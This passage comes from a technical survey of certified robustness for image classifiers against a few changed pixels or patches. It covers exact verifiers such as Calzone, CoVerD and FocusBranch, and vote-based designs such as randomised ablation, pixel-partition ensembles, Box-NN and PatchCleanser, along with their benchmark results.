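The second and fourth constraints force h to equal v when d is 1, and the first and third force h to equal 0 when d is 0, so the encoding is exact. The solver looks for the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, the network is robust. Otherwise, the solution is an adversarial example.

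To find the minimum, the solver first makes the problem easy by letting all the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values. It then splits the problem into cases, such as aᵢ = 0 and aᵢ = 1, until allowing fractions no longer affects the minimum. With fractional aᵢ, the constraints on z describe exactly the convex hull of the t-ball, because each pixel i moves by at most a share aᵢ of its range, and these shares add up to at most t. The solver therefore starts with the same convex set as the top-t bound, and splitting removes the images outside the t-ball. But each variable can double the number of cases, and a network may need thousands of variables for its ReLUs on top of the 784 for the pixels.

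In the tests published with Calzone, a verifier from 2023, this direct encoding failed to scale even at t = 3. Deng and colleagues later tested it with Gurobi, a commercial solver, counting each combination of a network, an image and a value of t as one case. For t from 3 to 6, Gurobi verified no cases on convolutional networks, but it verified 1,245 of 1,817 cases on fully connected ones, in 58.7 seconds on average. A 2026 version of the more elaborate method described next verified 1,235 of the same fully connected cases.

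So the direct encoding does not always fail at t = 3. These fully connected networks were small, with at most 1,536 neurons, and Deng and colleagues had trained five of the six to withstand Hamming-distance changes. Such training narrows the ranges of the ReLU inputs, so more of these inputs cannot change sign and their ReLUs need no variable. This probably explains much of the solver's success.

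### Larger blocks

Calzone verifies large blocks of pixels to cover the smaller sets inside them. If a network keeps its label however 50 particular pixels change, it also keeps it when only five of them change, since the other 45 can stay as they are. An ordinary box verifier can check the block of 50 because its pixels vary freely and the rest are fixed. One successful check therefore covers all 2.1 million sets of five pixels in the block.

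The blocks together must contain every set of t pixels. A collection with this property is a covering design, and the best-known small example is the Fano plane. It has seven points, which we can treat as the pixels of a tiny image, and seven blocks of three:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

Each of the 21 pairs of pixels lies in exactly one block. We can therefore verify robustness at t = 2 by checking seven blocks instead of 21 pairs. Fewer than seven three-pixel blocks could not cover all the pairs, because each block contains only three.

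Larger blocks reduce the work far more. An MNIST image has 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. A block of 40 pixels contains 658,008 of them, so a covering needs at least 3.7 million blocks. With blocks of 80, the minimum falls to about 101,000. Real coverings need more, because some sets of five usually fall in more than one block.

A large block is more likely to fail the check. The box for a block of 80 includes images with all 80 pixels changed, and the network may well misclassify one of those even if it withstands any five changes. The verifier's bounds may also be too loose. A failed block therefore does not show that the network is vulnerable. Calzone covers the failed block with smaller blocks and checks those instead. If {1, 2, 3} failed in the seven-pixel example, it would then check {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

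This refinement ends when a block has only t pixels. Its box is then a single face of the t-ball. If the bounds are still too loose, Calzone passes the face to a MILP solver. The solver's problem is much easier than the direct encoding because it has no variables for choosing pixels. The solver either proves the face safe or returns an adversarial example, which makes the method complete.

### Choosing the block sizes

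Most checks fail and waste time if the first blocks are too large, but there are too many blocks to check if they are too small. The best size depends on the network and the image, so Calzone first draws random blocks of different sizes and measures how often they pass and how long each check takes.

It then uses these measurements to plan the refinement. Let c(k) be the average time to check a block of k pixels, p(k) the share of such blocks that pass, and N(k, j) the number of blocks of j pixels needed to cover a block of k. A simplified formula for the expected time to settle a block of k pixels is

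T(k) = c(k) + (1 − p(k)) · (the smallest value of N(k, j) · T(j) for t ≤ j < k).

The planner uses dynamic programming, starting with blocks of t pixels, for which a failed check leads to the MILP solver, and working up to the full image. This determines how large the first blocks should be and how to divide any block that fails. The simplified formula is somewhat optimistic, because the parts of a failed block are more likely to fail than random blocks of the same size.

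In the seven-pixel example, suppose every check takes one second and every pair passes. Checking the pairs directly takes 21 seconds. Checking the blocks of three takes seven seconds, plus three more for each block that fails, so it is faster if at most four of the seven blocks fail.

Sampling does not weaken the guarantee, because Calzone certifies an image only after proving robustness for every set of t pixels. A poor estimate just makes verification slower. In the original tests, which went up to t = 5, Calzone typically took a few minutes per image and a few hours on the hardest ones.

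### Blocks from projective geometry

The first covering is the largest because it must cover the whole image. CoVerD, the verifier introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, replaces this covering with one derived from projective geometry and then refines failed blocks as Calzone does.

The Fano plane is the smallest case of the construction. If we number its points 1 to 7 and write the numbers in binary, from 001 to 111, three points form a block when their numbers have an even count of 1s in each position. For example, {3, 5, 6} is a block because its numbers are 011, 101 and 110, which have two 1s in each position.

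For larger t, the points are strings of t + 1 digits, taken from a number system with q elements, where q is a prime or a power of one. The all-zero string is left out, and strings that are multiples of one another count as the same point. Each block consists of the points that satisfy one linear equation. Such an equation has t + 1 coefficients, and requiring t given points to satisfy it imposes only t conditions on them. There is always a solution in which the coefficients are not all zero, so any t points lie together in some block. The number of points and the number of blocks are both

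(qᵗ⁺¹ − 1)/(q − 1),

which is 7 when t and q are both 2.

These geometries come only in certain sizes, and an image rarely has exactly the right number of pixels. CoVerD uses a geometry with more points than the image has pixels, assigns each pixel to a point, and deletes the remaining points from every block. The result still covers every set of t pixels, but the blocks no longer have the same size. If we delete points 6 and 7 from the Fano plane, for instance, the seven blocks become

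{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1}, {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}.

In a standard covering design, all blocks must be the same size. CoVerD keeps blocks of different sizes, because making them equal would mean enlarging some and splitting others, which adds unnecessary work.

It also has to choose among many geometries. Building each candidate just to find out how long it would take to verify would use too much time and memory, so CoVerD predicts the block sizes from formulas for their mean and variance. If the geometry has M points, each block has K of them, and the image has n pixels, then

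mean = nK/M and variance = n · (K/M) · (1 − K/M) · (M − n)/(M − 1).

The formulas hold whichever points we delete, because every point lies in the same number of blocks as every other point, and every pair lies in the same number of blocks as every other pair. In the last example, the mean is 5 · 3/7 = 15/7, which matches the average of the seven sizes listed. CoVerD combines the predicted sizes with the pass rates and times from its samples to pick the geometry with the lowest expected time. It generates the blocks only as it needs them.

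In one run, CoVerD took 23.49 minutes and used 292,561 blocks, which is the number for t = 4 and q = 23. For a 28 by 28 image, the formulas give an average of 34 pixels per block, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The image has 15.6 billion sets of four pixels, so each block covers more than 53,000 of them on average.

A covering with exactly 34 pixels in every block would need at least 336,000 blocks, so it could not be this small. Unequal sizes help because the number of four-pixel sets in a block grows quickly with the block's size. A block of 40 pixels contains 91,390 such sets and a block of 28 contains 20,475. These two blocks average 34 pixels and about 55,900 sets, while a single block of 34 contains 46,376.

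On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times faster than Calzone at t = 4 and 5.1 times faster at t = 5. It also proved robustness for some images at t = 6. These tests used eight A100 graphics processors, with a limit of five hours per image.

### A smaller neighbourhood in each block

CoVerD originally checked each block as a box, which lets all of its pixels change at once, more than the guarantee requires. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box with the t-ball inside the block, where at most t pixels can change, and checked it with the top-t bound. More blocks pass this check, so CoVerD can start with larger blocks.

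Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the two versions at the largest t used for each network in the CoVerD tests, with three runs per image. The table shows the speed-up on images found to be robust.

| Network | t | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4 | 4.68 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, standard version | 5 | 7.07 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 6 | 5.89 |
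| MNIST, medium convolutional | 5 | 3.00 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 3 | 1.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 5 | 3.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 4 | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 3 | 1.45 |

The geometric mean is 3.16. On images that were not robust, the new version ranged from slightly slower to five times faster, and it was slower only when both versions finished within minutes.

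The speed-up was smallest on the large MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network. Deng and colleagues report that the bounds on these two networks are so loose that their own verifier depends heavily on the MILP solver even at t = 3. The top-t bound cannot help much there, because once a block has shrunk to t pixels, the t-ball inside it and its box are the same set.

### Fixing only some of the changes

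Calzone and CoVerD divide the problem into cases, each of which confines all the changed pixels to one block. For five changed pixels (t = 5), even a block of 80 pixels covers only 24 million of the 2.4 trillion possible sets. FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' verifier, can instead fix the location of one or two changes and let the others fall anywhere in the image.

It works with nodes, each defined by a set of pixels S and a level l. A node contains every image in the t-ball that has at most t − l changed pixels outside S, so if an image in the node has exactly t changed pixels, at least l of them lie in S.

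Deng and colleagues give an example with eight pixels and t = 4, in which S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. This node includes an image with changes to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only two of those pixels (5 and 6) lie outside S, but not an image with changes to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three of those (2, 4 and 5) do.

FocusBranch computes a lower bound on the margin over the node. If the bound is positive, the node is safe. Otherwise it replaces the node with smaller ones, in one of two ways:

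- If S has more than l pixels, it uses a covering design to replace S with smaller sets that together contain every group of l pixels from S. In the example, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs. If two changed pixels lie in S, at least one of these sets contains both, so the three new nodes, still at level 2, cover everything in the old one.
- If S has exactly l pixels, it adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. The node with S = {1, 3} and l = 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each of the other six pixels.

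When S has t pixels and the level is t, the node is a single face of the ball. FocusBranch cannot divide the node further, so if the bound fails, it calls the MILP solver.

The bound itself needs only a small change to the top-t method. To minimise a linear function g over a node, we first take the l most harmful pixels in S, then the t − l most harmful of all the pixels not yet taken:

lowest value of g on the node = g(x) − (the sum of the l largest sᵢ in S) − (the sum of the t − l largest remaining sᵢ),

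where sᵢ is the most that pixel i can lower g. In the example, this selects pixels 1 and 7 from S, then pixels 2 and 4. Over the whole ball, the top-t bound would select pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, a combination that the node excludes because all four lie outside S.

For example, suppose pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 can lower g by 9, 8, 7 and 6, pixels 1 and 7 can lower it by 4 and 3, and pixels 3 and 8 by 1 each. Then g can fall by 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30 over the whole ball, but by only 4 + 3 + 9 + 8 = 24 over the node. The range of each hidden unit narrows in the same way, which also makes the lines that bound the ReLUs more accurate.

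### Why a low level can save so much work

Each node at a low level covers a huge number of pixel sets. For an MNIST image and t = 5, level 1 has 784 nodes, each with a single pixel in S. If FocusBranch can prove all of them safe, those 784 checks establish the entire guarantee. At level 2, a node with two pixels in S covers all 79 million sets of five that include both pixels.

Proving a node safe also lets FocusBranch skip later ones. For example, if it has proved that no attack involving pixels 10 and 20 succeeds, it can skip every set of three pixels that contains both. It needs to check three pixels together only if the bound has failed for all three pairs among them. If the failed pairs are exactly those among 50 sensitive pixels, only 19,600 of the image's 80 million sets of three remain.

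Before this, Bunel and colleagues (2024) added one position at a time to verify networks that reconstruct signals with few nonzero entries. Deng and colleagues combine this idea with covering designs and choose between them for each image. Their planner samples nodes at every level, estimates pass rates and times as Calzone does, and starts at the level with the lowest predicted total time. At level 0, a single node contains the whole t-ball, and its bound is the ordinary top-t bound. If the planner starts at level t, FocusBranch follows the same strategy as CoVerD with the top-t bound.

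In a test on one fully connected network at t = 5, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 candidate images robust. It proved 49 when it used only the method that adds pixels, and 56 when it used only covering designs.

The lower levels help far less on convolutional networks, where a first-layer unit may depend on only nine pixels. If even one change can fall anywhere, the bound for every such unit must allow for a change to the most harmful of its nine pixels, so the ranges stay wide no matter where the fixed changes are. In a fully connected network, one free change is a much smaller part of the total. The planner therefore started at level t for almost all the convolutional cases that FocusBranch verified.

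### How much FocusBranch improves on earlier tools

Deng and colleagues tested 11 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks at four values of t, using 100 images per network. They again counted only correctly classified images with no known adversarial example as candidates for a proof, and they gave each tool 30 minutes per case.

| t | Candidate cases | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with the top-t bound |
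|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

At t = 5, the original CoVerD verified 100 cases, all but one of them on convolutional networks. On the fully connected networks, CoVerD with the top-t bound verified 179 cases and FocusBranch verified 367. The time limit put both versions of CoVerD at a disadvantage, since their own tests had allowed five hours per image.

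Much of FocusBranch's improvement over CoVerD on convolutional networks comes from checking hundreds of nodes together on a graphics processor, whereas CoVerD checks its blocks separately. Deng and colleagues reran FocusBranch and CoVerD with the top-t bound on a single processor without parallel work, mostly at t = 5 and t = 6. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch verified 292 cases, compared with 197 for CoVerD, and was 5.5 times faster on the cases that both verified. On convolutional networks, it verified 140 cases, compared with 155 for CoVerD, and was only 1.1 times faster. With parallel work restored, it was 11.5 times faster on the convolutional networks.

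Small differences between the tools' totals mean little. When Deng and colleagues repeated the single-processor test on one network, the FocusBranch total rose from 15 to 18 and the CoVerD total fell from 18 to 12, which reversed their order. They attribute this mainly to timing noise, which can lead the planner to choose a different plan. A later version of FocusBranch smooths the timing measurements, and in their tests it chose the same plan every time.

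FocusBranch called Gurobi in only 7.4% of the cases it verified across all its tests, so the improvement does not come from a faster exact solver. Deng and colleagues also tried replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier designed for neural networks, on their smallest network at t = 3, and found it ten times slower on average.

The comparison leaves out auto_LiRPA because it certified some images for which other tools had found adversarial examples. The fault is in the program's code for Hamming distance, not in the top-t formula. The code assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, but some of the networks take rescaled inputs. If the true range is wider, the program underestimates how much a pixel's value can change, and its certificate may be false.

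### Where exact verification stops

Allowing one more pixel to change can make most of the images too hard to verify. On the fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, before retraining, the share of candidates that FocusBranch verified fell from 69% at t = 5 to 22% at t = 6. On the medium Fashion-MNIST network, it verified all 68 candidates at t = 3 but only 4 of 47 at t = 6. The others reached the time limit.

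Network size is another limit. Most of the networks in these tests have between 384 and 4,852 neurons. The largest, a convolutional MNIST network, has 34,688. Deng and colleagues tested it only at t = 3, on ten images, and raised the time limit to an hour. On a server with four H100 graphics processors, FocusBranch verified eight of the nine images that the network classified correctly, in about 13 minutes each on average.

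Exact results for CIFAR-10 also stop at t = 3. Of ten images, the network misclassified one, and four had known adversarial examples. FocusBranch verified four of the remaining five, taking about five minutes each on average.

On CIFAR-10, the main obstacle is loose bounds rather than the number of pixel sets. FocusBranch usually handles the 15.6 billion sets of four pixels in an MNIST image, and a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image has only 178 million sets of three. But each colour pixel has three values, so changing three pixels lets nine values vary, which loosens the bounds. FocusBranch chooses the slopes of its ReLU lines by a fixed rule. Deng and colleagues suggest that optimising the slopes could tighten the bound of every node, although each check would then take longer.

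A 224 by 224 photograph has about 2 × 10¹³ sets of three pixels, fewer than an MNIST digit has sets of six. But the networks that classify such photographs typically have millions of neurons, and exact verifiers already depend heavily on slow MILP calls for a network with 34,688 neurons.

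## Can a classifier be built so that the guarantee is easy to prove?

If we are free to choose the classifier, we can make the guarantee easy to prove by having the classifier take a vote in which each pixel affects only a limited number of votes. The proof then only requires counting votes, whatever networks cast them. This avoids the verifier's task of working out how far a few changed pixels can move the output of a finished network. Most of the largest guarantees against arbitrary pixel changes come from such designs, but these designs usually make the classifier less accurate.

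### Hiding most of the image

Recall that randomised ablation, the method of Levine and Feizi, takes a vote over copies of an image that each show k random pixels. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k pixels out of n, which is also the number of possible copies. For a given class, let p(x) be the share of all these copies of x that the base network assigns to it. If z differs from x in at most t pixels, then

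|p(z) − p(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(n − t, k)/C(n, k).

The proof is short. If none of the k chosen positions is a changed pixel, the copies of x and z that show those positions are identical, so the base network gives them the same label. Only copies that show at least one changed pixel can receive a different label. There are C(n − t, k) ways to choose k positions that avoid all t changed pixels, so the share of copies that show at least one is Δ. The share of copies assigned to any class therefore changes by at most Δ.

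A class therefore keeps its majority whenever p(x) − Δ is greater than 0.5. For example, an image with ten pixels has 45 copies that show two pixels each, and any given pixel appears in nine of them. If 36 copies vote for the winning class, changing one pixel leaves it at least 27 votes, which is still a majority. Changing two pixels affects 17 copies and could leave it only 19 votes, so the certified radius is 1.

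For MNIST with k = 45, each pixel appears in 5.7% of the copies. Changing 8 pixels affects 37.8% of the copies (Δ), so the winning class needs at least 87.8% of the vote for a certificate of 8. For 11 pixels, Δ is 48.0% and the class needs 98.0%. For 12, Δ is 51.1%, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. The certificate therefore cannot exceed 11 pixels when k = 45, although the classifier may withstand more changes.

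The base network also has to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi give it two numbers per greyscale pixel, the brightness s and its complement 1 − s, and encode a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no real brightness produces. This encoding helps only slightly, since the median certified radius on MNIST fell from 8 to 7 when they filled hidden pixels with the average grey instead.

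### How many pixels to show

Showing fewer pixels lowers Δ, because each copy is less likely to include a changed pixel, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. The table shows this trade-off on MNIST. The second column follows from the formula for Δ, and the other results are Levine and Feizi's.

| Pixels shown (k) | Largest possible certificate | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
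| 5 | 101 | 32.3% | none |
| 10 | 52 | 74.9% | 0 |
| 20 | 26 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 11 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 98.8% | 4 |

With k = 10, the formula would allow a certificate of 52 pixels, but the votes are too divided for the actual certificate to come close. With k = 100, the votes are nearly unanimous, so the formula limits the certificate's size.

On ImageNet, the formula is the main limit on the certificates of correctly classified images. Levine and Feizi tested 400 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. With k = 1,000, the classifier labelled 61% of them correctly, and the median certificate among those was 33 pixels, out of a possible 34 under the formula. The median was 63 out of a possible 69 with k = 500, and 16 out of a possible 17 with k = 2,000. The overall median for k = 1,000 is 16 because it includes the misclassified images. A better base network could raise the overall median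 by classifying more photographs correctly, but it could add only a pixel or so to the certificates of most photographs that are already classified correctly.

There is more room for improvement on CIFAR-10, where the base network with k = 75 correctly labelled 99.3% of the ablated training images but only 74.1% of the ablated test images. This overfitting surprised Levine and Feizi, because the network rarely sees the same selection of pixels twice. Reducing it would give the winning class more votes and so enlarge the certificates, without changing the theory.

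### Replacing pixels with noise

At about the same time, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) developed a related method in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Each pixel of a copy keeps its value with probability α and otherwise takes one of the other possible values at random. An altered image can then produce any copy that the original can, but with a different probability.

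Their proof finds the worst possible outcome of the vote when all we know about the base network is the winning class's share p. It sorts the copies by their likelihood ratio, the probability of getting that copy from the original divided by the probability of getting it from the altered image. In the worst case, the winning class's votes come from the copies with the highest ratios, because the attack reduces the probability of those copies by the largest factor.

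For example, suppose the pixels are black or white, α is 0.8, p is 90%, and the attacker changes one pixel. That pixel has its original value in 80% of the copies of the original image, but in only 20% of the copies of the altered one. In the worst case, the class wins every copy with the original value, which gives it 80 of its 90 percentage points. The other ten come from the remaining 20% of copies, so it wins half of those. After the attack, the class gets 20% of the vote from the first group and half of 80%, or 40%, from the second. Its total is 60%, still a majority, so the classifier is robust to one changed pixel. The same calculation shows that any p above 87.5% is enough.

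With two classes, we cannot prove a better guarantee from p alone. Lee and colleagues show that we can prove a better one if we know more about the base classifier, for instance that it is a decision tree.

The same reasoning gives Levine and Feizi's bound. A copy that shows a changed pixel can come from only one of the two images, and every other copy is equally likely to come from either. In the worst case, the winning class loses all the copies that show a changed pixel, which leaves it with p − Δ.

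Ablation nevertheless gave much larger certificates. Its median on MNIST was 8 pixels, compared with 4 for Lee and colleagues' noise method, whose ImageNet median, as mentioned earlier, covered a single colour channel. Levine and Feizi explain the difference by noting that the noise method does not mark which pixels are genuine. They compared the two methods on an image of ImageNet's size, counting each channel separately and setting both to certify one change at the same share of the vote. About a tenth of the values survived in both cases. If all values are equally likely, an ablated copy carries 116,168 bits of information about the original and a noisy copy about 50,590. Real photographs are far more predictable than this assumes, but a base network given noisy copies still has to guess which values to trust.

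### Using the runner-up's votes

Levine and Feizi's experiments certified an image only if the winning class was sure to keep more than half of the vote. This treats all the other votes as if they belonged to a single rival. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the winner and the runner-up, it is enough that

p₁ − p₂ > 2Δ,

since the attack can take at most Δ from the first and add at most Δ to the second. With k = 25 and ten changed pixels on MNIST, Δ is 27.8%. The majority rule then requires 77.8% of the vote, but a class with 70% is also safe if no rival has more than 10%. Levine and Feizi proved this version too, but it requires reliable estimates for every class at once.

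Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this condition is essentially the best possible. If we know only these shares, there is always some base network for which one more changed pixel could overturn or tie the vote. They also round the estimates, because every share is a multiple of 1/C(n, k), but for MNIST with k = 25 those multiples are only about 10⁻⁴⁷ apart. Hammoudeh and Lowd later tested this version of ablation and found a median guarantee of 10 pixels on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with 8 and 7 for the original. The rounding is too small to explain this gain, which most likely comes from using the runner-up's share and larger samples.

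The main contribution of Jia and colleagues is a guarantee that a label stays among the top few. To push a label out of the top three, an attacker has to raise three rivals to its level, dividing the available votes among them. Suppose the true label has 40% of the vote, the next three have 20%, 15% and 10%, and the attacker can change at most Δ = 12%. The true label keeps at least 40 − 12 = 28%, but it could lose first place because the top rival could reach 20 + 12 = 32%. The second and third rivals start with 25% together and can reach at most 37%, so the weaker of the two has at most 18.5%. That is below 28%, so the true label stays in the top three.

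On ImageNet, their classifier kept the true label in the top three for 69.2% of the images, no matter how an attacker changed five pixels. An L2 certificate converted to pixels guaranteed this for 9.0%. The method is also nearly optimal for several labels, because no certificate based on the same shares can cover more than one additional pixel.

### Giving each model its own pixels

Random selections overlap, so one pixel appears in a huge number of copies, and the classifier can only estimate the vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, avoid both problems by dividing the pixels among T models, so that each pixel belongs to exactly one. Each model learns to classify images from its own pixels, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes.

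Changing one pixel can alter at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to a rival, which reduces the gap between them by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the certified radius is

(a − b)/2, rounded down,

after subtracting one from the gap if a tie would go to the runner-up. For example, suppose 60 models vote on a digit, 40 for "7", 14 for "1" and six for other labels, and ties go to the smaller digit. The gap is 26, or 25 after the correction, so the radius is 12. Thirteen changes could produce a tie at 27 votes each, and the "1" would win.

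Votes for other labels don't help the winner in this count, but a run-off election uses them. It takes the two labels with the most votes, then counts how many models score each one above the other. Suppose four models vote A, A, B and C, ties go to the earlier letter, and the models that voted for B and C both have A as their second choice. Under simple voting, an attacker who switches one A vote to B makes B the winner. In a run-off between A and B, the model that voted for C scores A higher, so the two labels tie and A wins. The run-off raises the certified radius from 0 to 1.

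With run-offs, Hammoudeh and Lowd achieved median radii of 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 ensemble had 115 models, each of which used only about nine pixels, and it classified 62.4% of unaltered images correctly. A smaller ensemble with a median radius of 10 had an accuracy of 75.0%, compared with 64.7% for ablation at the same radius.

The partition does better even though an attacker can affect a slightly larger share of its votes. With 60 models on MNIST, each sees about 13 pixels, and 12 well-chosen changes can affect 12 of the 60 votes, or 20%. In randomised ablation with k = 13, 12 changes affect 18.3% of the copies. The partition's advantage probably comes from its models, because each specialises in one selection of pixels, while an ablation network has to handle every possible selection. Hammoudeh and Lowd also spread each model's pixels evenly across the image,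 which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random division.

The guarantee also covers changes to the training data. For example, if each sensor in a network supplies one feature, an attacker who controls a sensor can falsify its readings in every training example and in the input to classify, but this affects only one model. Randomised ablation gives no protection against corrupted training data.

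The models can also be decision trees, which often work well on tabular data. On a weather dataset with 128 features, the task was to predict the temperature to within 3°C. The ensemble's median guarantee covered changes to four features, compared with one for ablation.

### Measuring the distance to boxes

A classifier can also have a simple guarantee without voting. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) proposes Box-NN, a variant of nearest-neighbour classification. It stores boxes, each with a label and an interval for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels whose values lie outside their intervals, which is the fewest pixels we would have to change to move the image into the box. The classifier returns the label of the nearest box.

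Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one. After t changes, the first box is at most d₁ + t away, and every box with a different label is at least d₂ − t away, so the label cannot change if

t < (d₂ − d₁)/2.

An image at distance 5 from a box labelled "3" and at distance 20 from every box with another label therefore has a certified radius of 7.

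The guarantee is trivial to check, but the classifier is harder to train. Small changes to the intervals usually leave the number of pixels outside them unchanged, so the gradient of this count is zero almost everywhere. Pal and colleagues instead train with the distance by which each pixel misses its interval, then classify using the count.

Box-NN has a median certified radius of 13 on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST its median is 22, compared with 16 for ablation. These Box-NN medians may be one pixel too high. The theorem requires t to be strictly less than half the difference between the distances, but the formula for certified accuracy also counts images for which t is exactly half, in which case the two boxes could end up equally far away. If the true MNIST median is 12, Box-NN only matches Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble. Other methods certify more images at small radii. Pal and colleagues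 also acknowledge that such boxes are hard to learn for more complicated data.

A theorem about the data motivates the design of Box-NN. If some classifier withstands t changes on nearly all images, then nearly all images of at least one class must lie in a region with a volume of at most C · exp(−t²/n), where the space of all images has volume 1 and C is at least 1. This bound is very weak for MNIST at the radii certified so far. For t = 13 and n = 784, the exponential is 0.81, so the region could fill four fifths of the space. A second theorem reasons from the data to the classifier, which is closer to what Box-NN does. It shows that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy regions that are far enough apart in Hamming distance.

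### The largest guarantees so far

The table lists the median certified radii for arbitrary changes to pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the medians for Jia and colleagues' version of ablation.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, Lee and colleagues | 4 | – | – | 1 channel |
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 10 | – | 10 | – |
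| Separate pixels, Hammoudeh and Lowd | 12 | – | 13 | – |
| Box-NN, Pal and colleagues | 13 | 22 | – | – |

Papers from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to have raised these medians. Some recent work applies smoothing to graphs and text instead, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average certified radius of 2.02 for a detector based on GPT-4o. Work on patches has progressed much more.

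### Defences against patches

The earlier example of 2 by 2 blocks showed that a patch affects fewer votes if each copy shows adjacent pixels. Levine and Feizi obtained their best results with vertical bands. Each copy shows a band s pixels wide and hides the rest, so a CIFAR-10 image has only 32 copies, one for each position of the band. A patch m pixels wide overlaps the visible band in m + s − 1 copies. With s = 4, a 5 by 5 patch can affect eight votes, so the winner is safe if it leads every rival by more than 16 votes.

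Because there are so few copies, the classifier can count every vote, and the guarantee holds with certainty. On CIFAR-10, it certified 57.6% of the images against any 5 by 5 patch and classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly. Certified training by Chiang and colleagues had certified 30.3% and classified 47.8% correctly. On ImageNet, the classifier using bands certified only 13.9% of the images against a 42 by 42 patch.

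Such a guarantee depends heavily on the shape of the patch. A horizontal strip 24 pixels long and one pixel high overlaps at least 24 of the 32 bands, so no lead is large enough to certify an image, and certified accuracy is zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against any 24 changed pixels, whether they form a patch or are scattered across the image. Against a 5 by 5 square, it certified 41.0%, fewer than the bands did.

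PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, hides a small part of the image instead of most of it. It uses a set of masks large enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. Suppose the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The true label can then be recovered from a patched image in two steps:

1. Apply each mask on its own. At least one mask covers the patch, and that copy gets the true label. If all the copies agree, their label is therefore correct.
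2. If they disagree, add every possible second mask to each copy. A copy whose first mask covers the patch keeps the true label throughout. A copy with a wrong label changes it when the second mask covers the patch, because the result is then a clean image under two masks. Only the true label survives every second mask.

This works much better on photographs, because the network still receives most of the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Such a patch contains about 1,000 pixels, whereas the median guarantee for scattered pixels is 16.

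However, the network must classify masked images correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on two ordinary traffic-sign networks and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images, because the networks misclassified masked signs. Training them on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each image required 666 runs of the network, one for each way to choose one or two masks from a set of 36.

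In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second round by covering every possible patch with k different masks. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, but this figure is doubtful because an attacker could exploit their voting rule. If the masked copies disagree and some label has exactly k votes, the rule returns that label, assuming that its votes come from the k copies in which a mask covers the patch. With 30 masks and k = 6, an attacker could use a patch that changes exactly six votes to the same wrong label. The rule would then return that label, even though the true label has the other 24 votes. The theorems in the main text concern where to place the masks and do not rule this out.

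Another weakness of double masking is that its guarantee applies to a clean image, and a user cannot tell whether an incoming image is clean. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if a patch has fooled the network, PatchCleanser's test can never certify the patched image. The test requires every masked copy to get the same label as the image itself, but covering the patch restores the true label. Their method uses up to four masks to handle clean and patched images separately. It certified 35.1% of ImageNet images after an attack with a patch of size 16, whereas PatchCURE, an earlier defence, certified none. Voting methods do not have this problem because their certificates apply to any image, clean or not.

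### What these guarantees cost

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the original network, as *Position* (2025) also notes. This is a serious limitation for an auditor who has to assess a network already in use. It matters much less to someone who can deploy the smoothed classifier instead.

Changing the classifier also makes the proof easy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing bounds hold whatever the model's architecture. A larger base network makes each run slower but the proof no harder, which is why ablation works on ImageNet while exact verifiers struggle with tens of thousands of neurons. But a bound that holds for every base network has to allow for the worst one. Jia and colleagues' result means that no certificate can do much better unless it uses information about the particular network.

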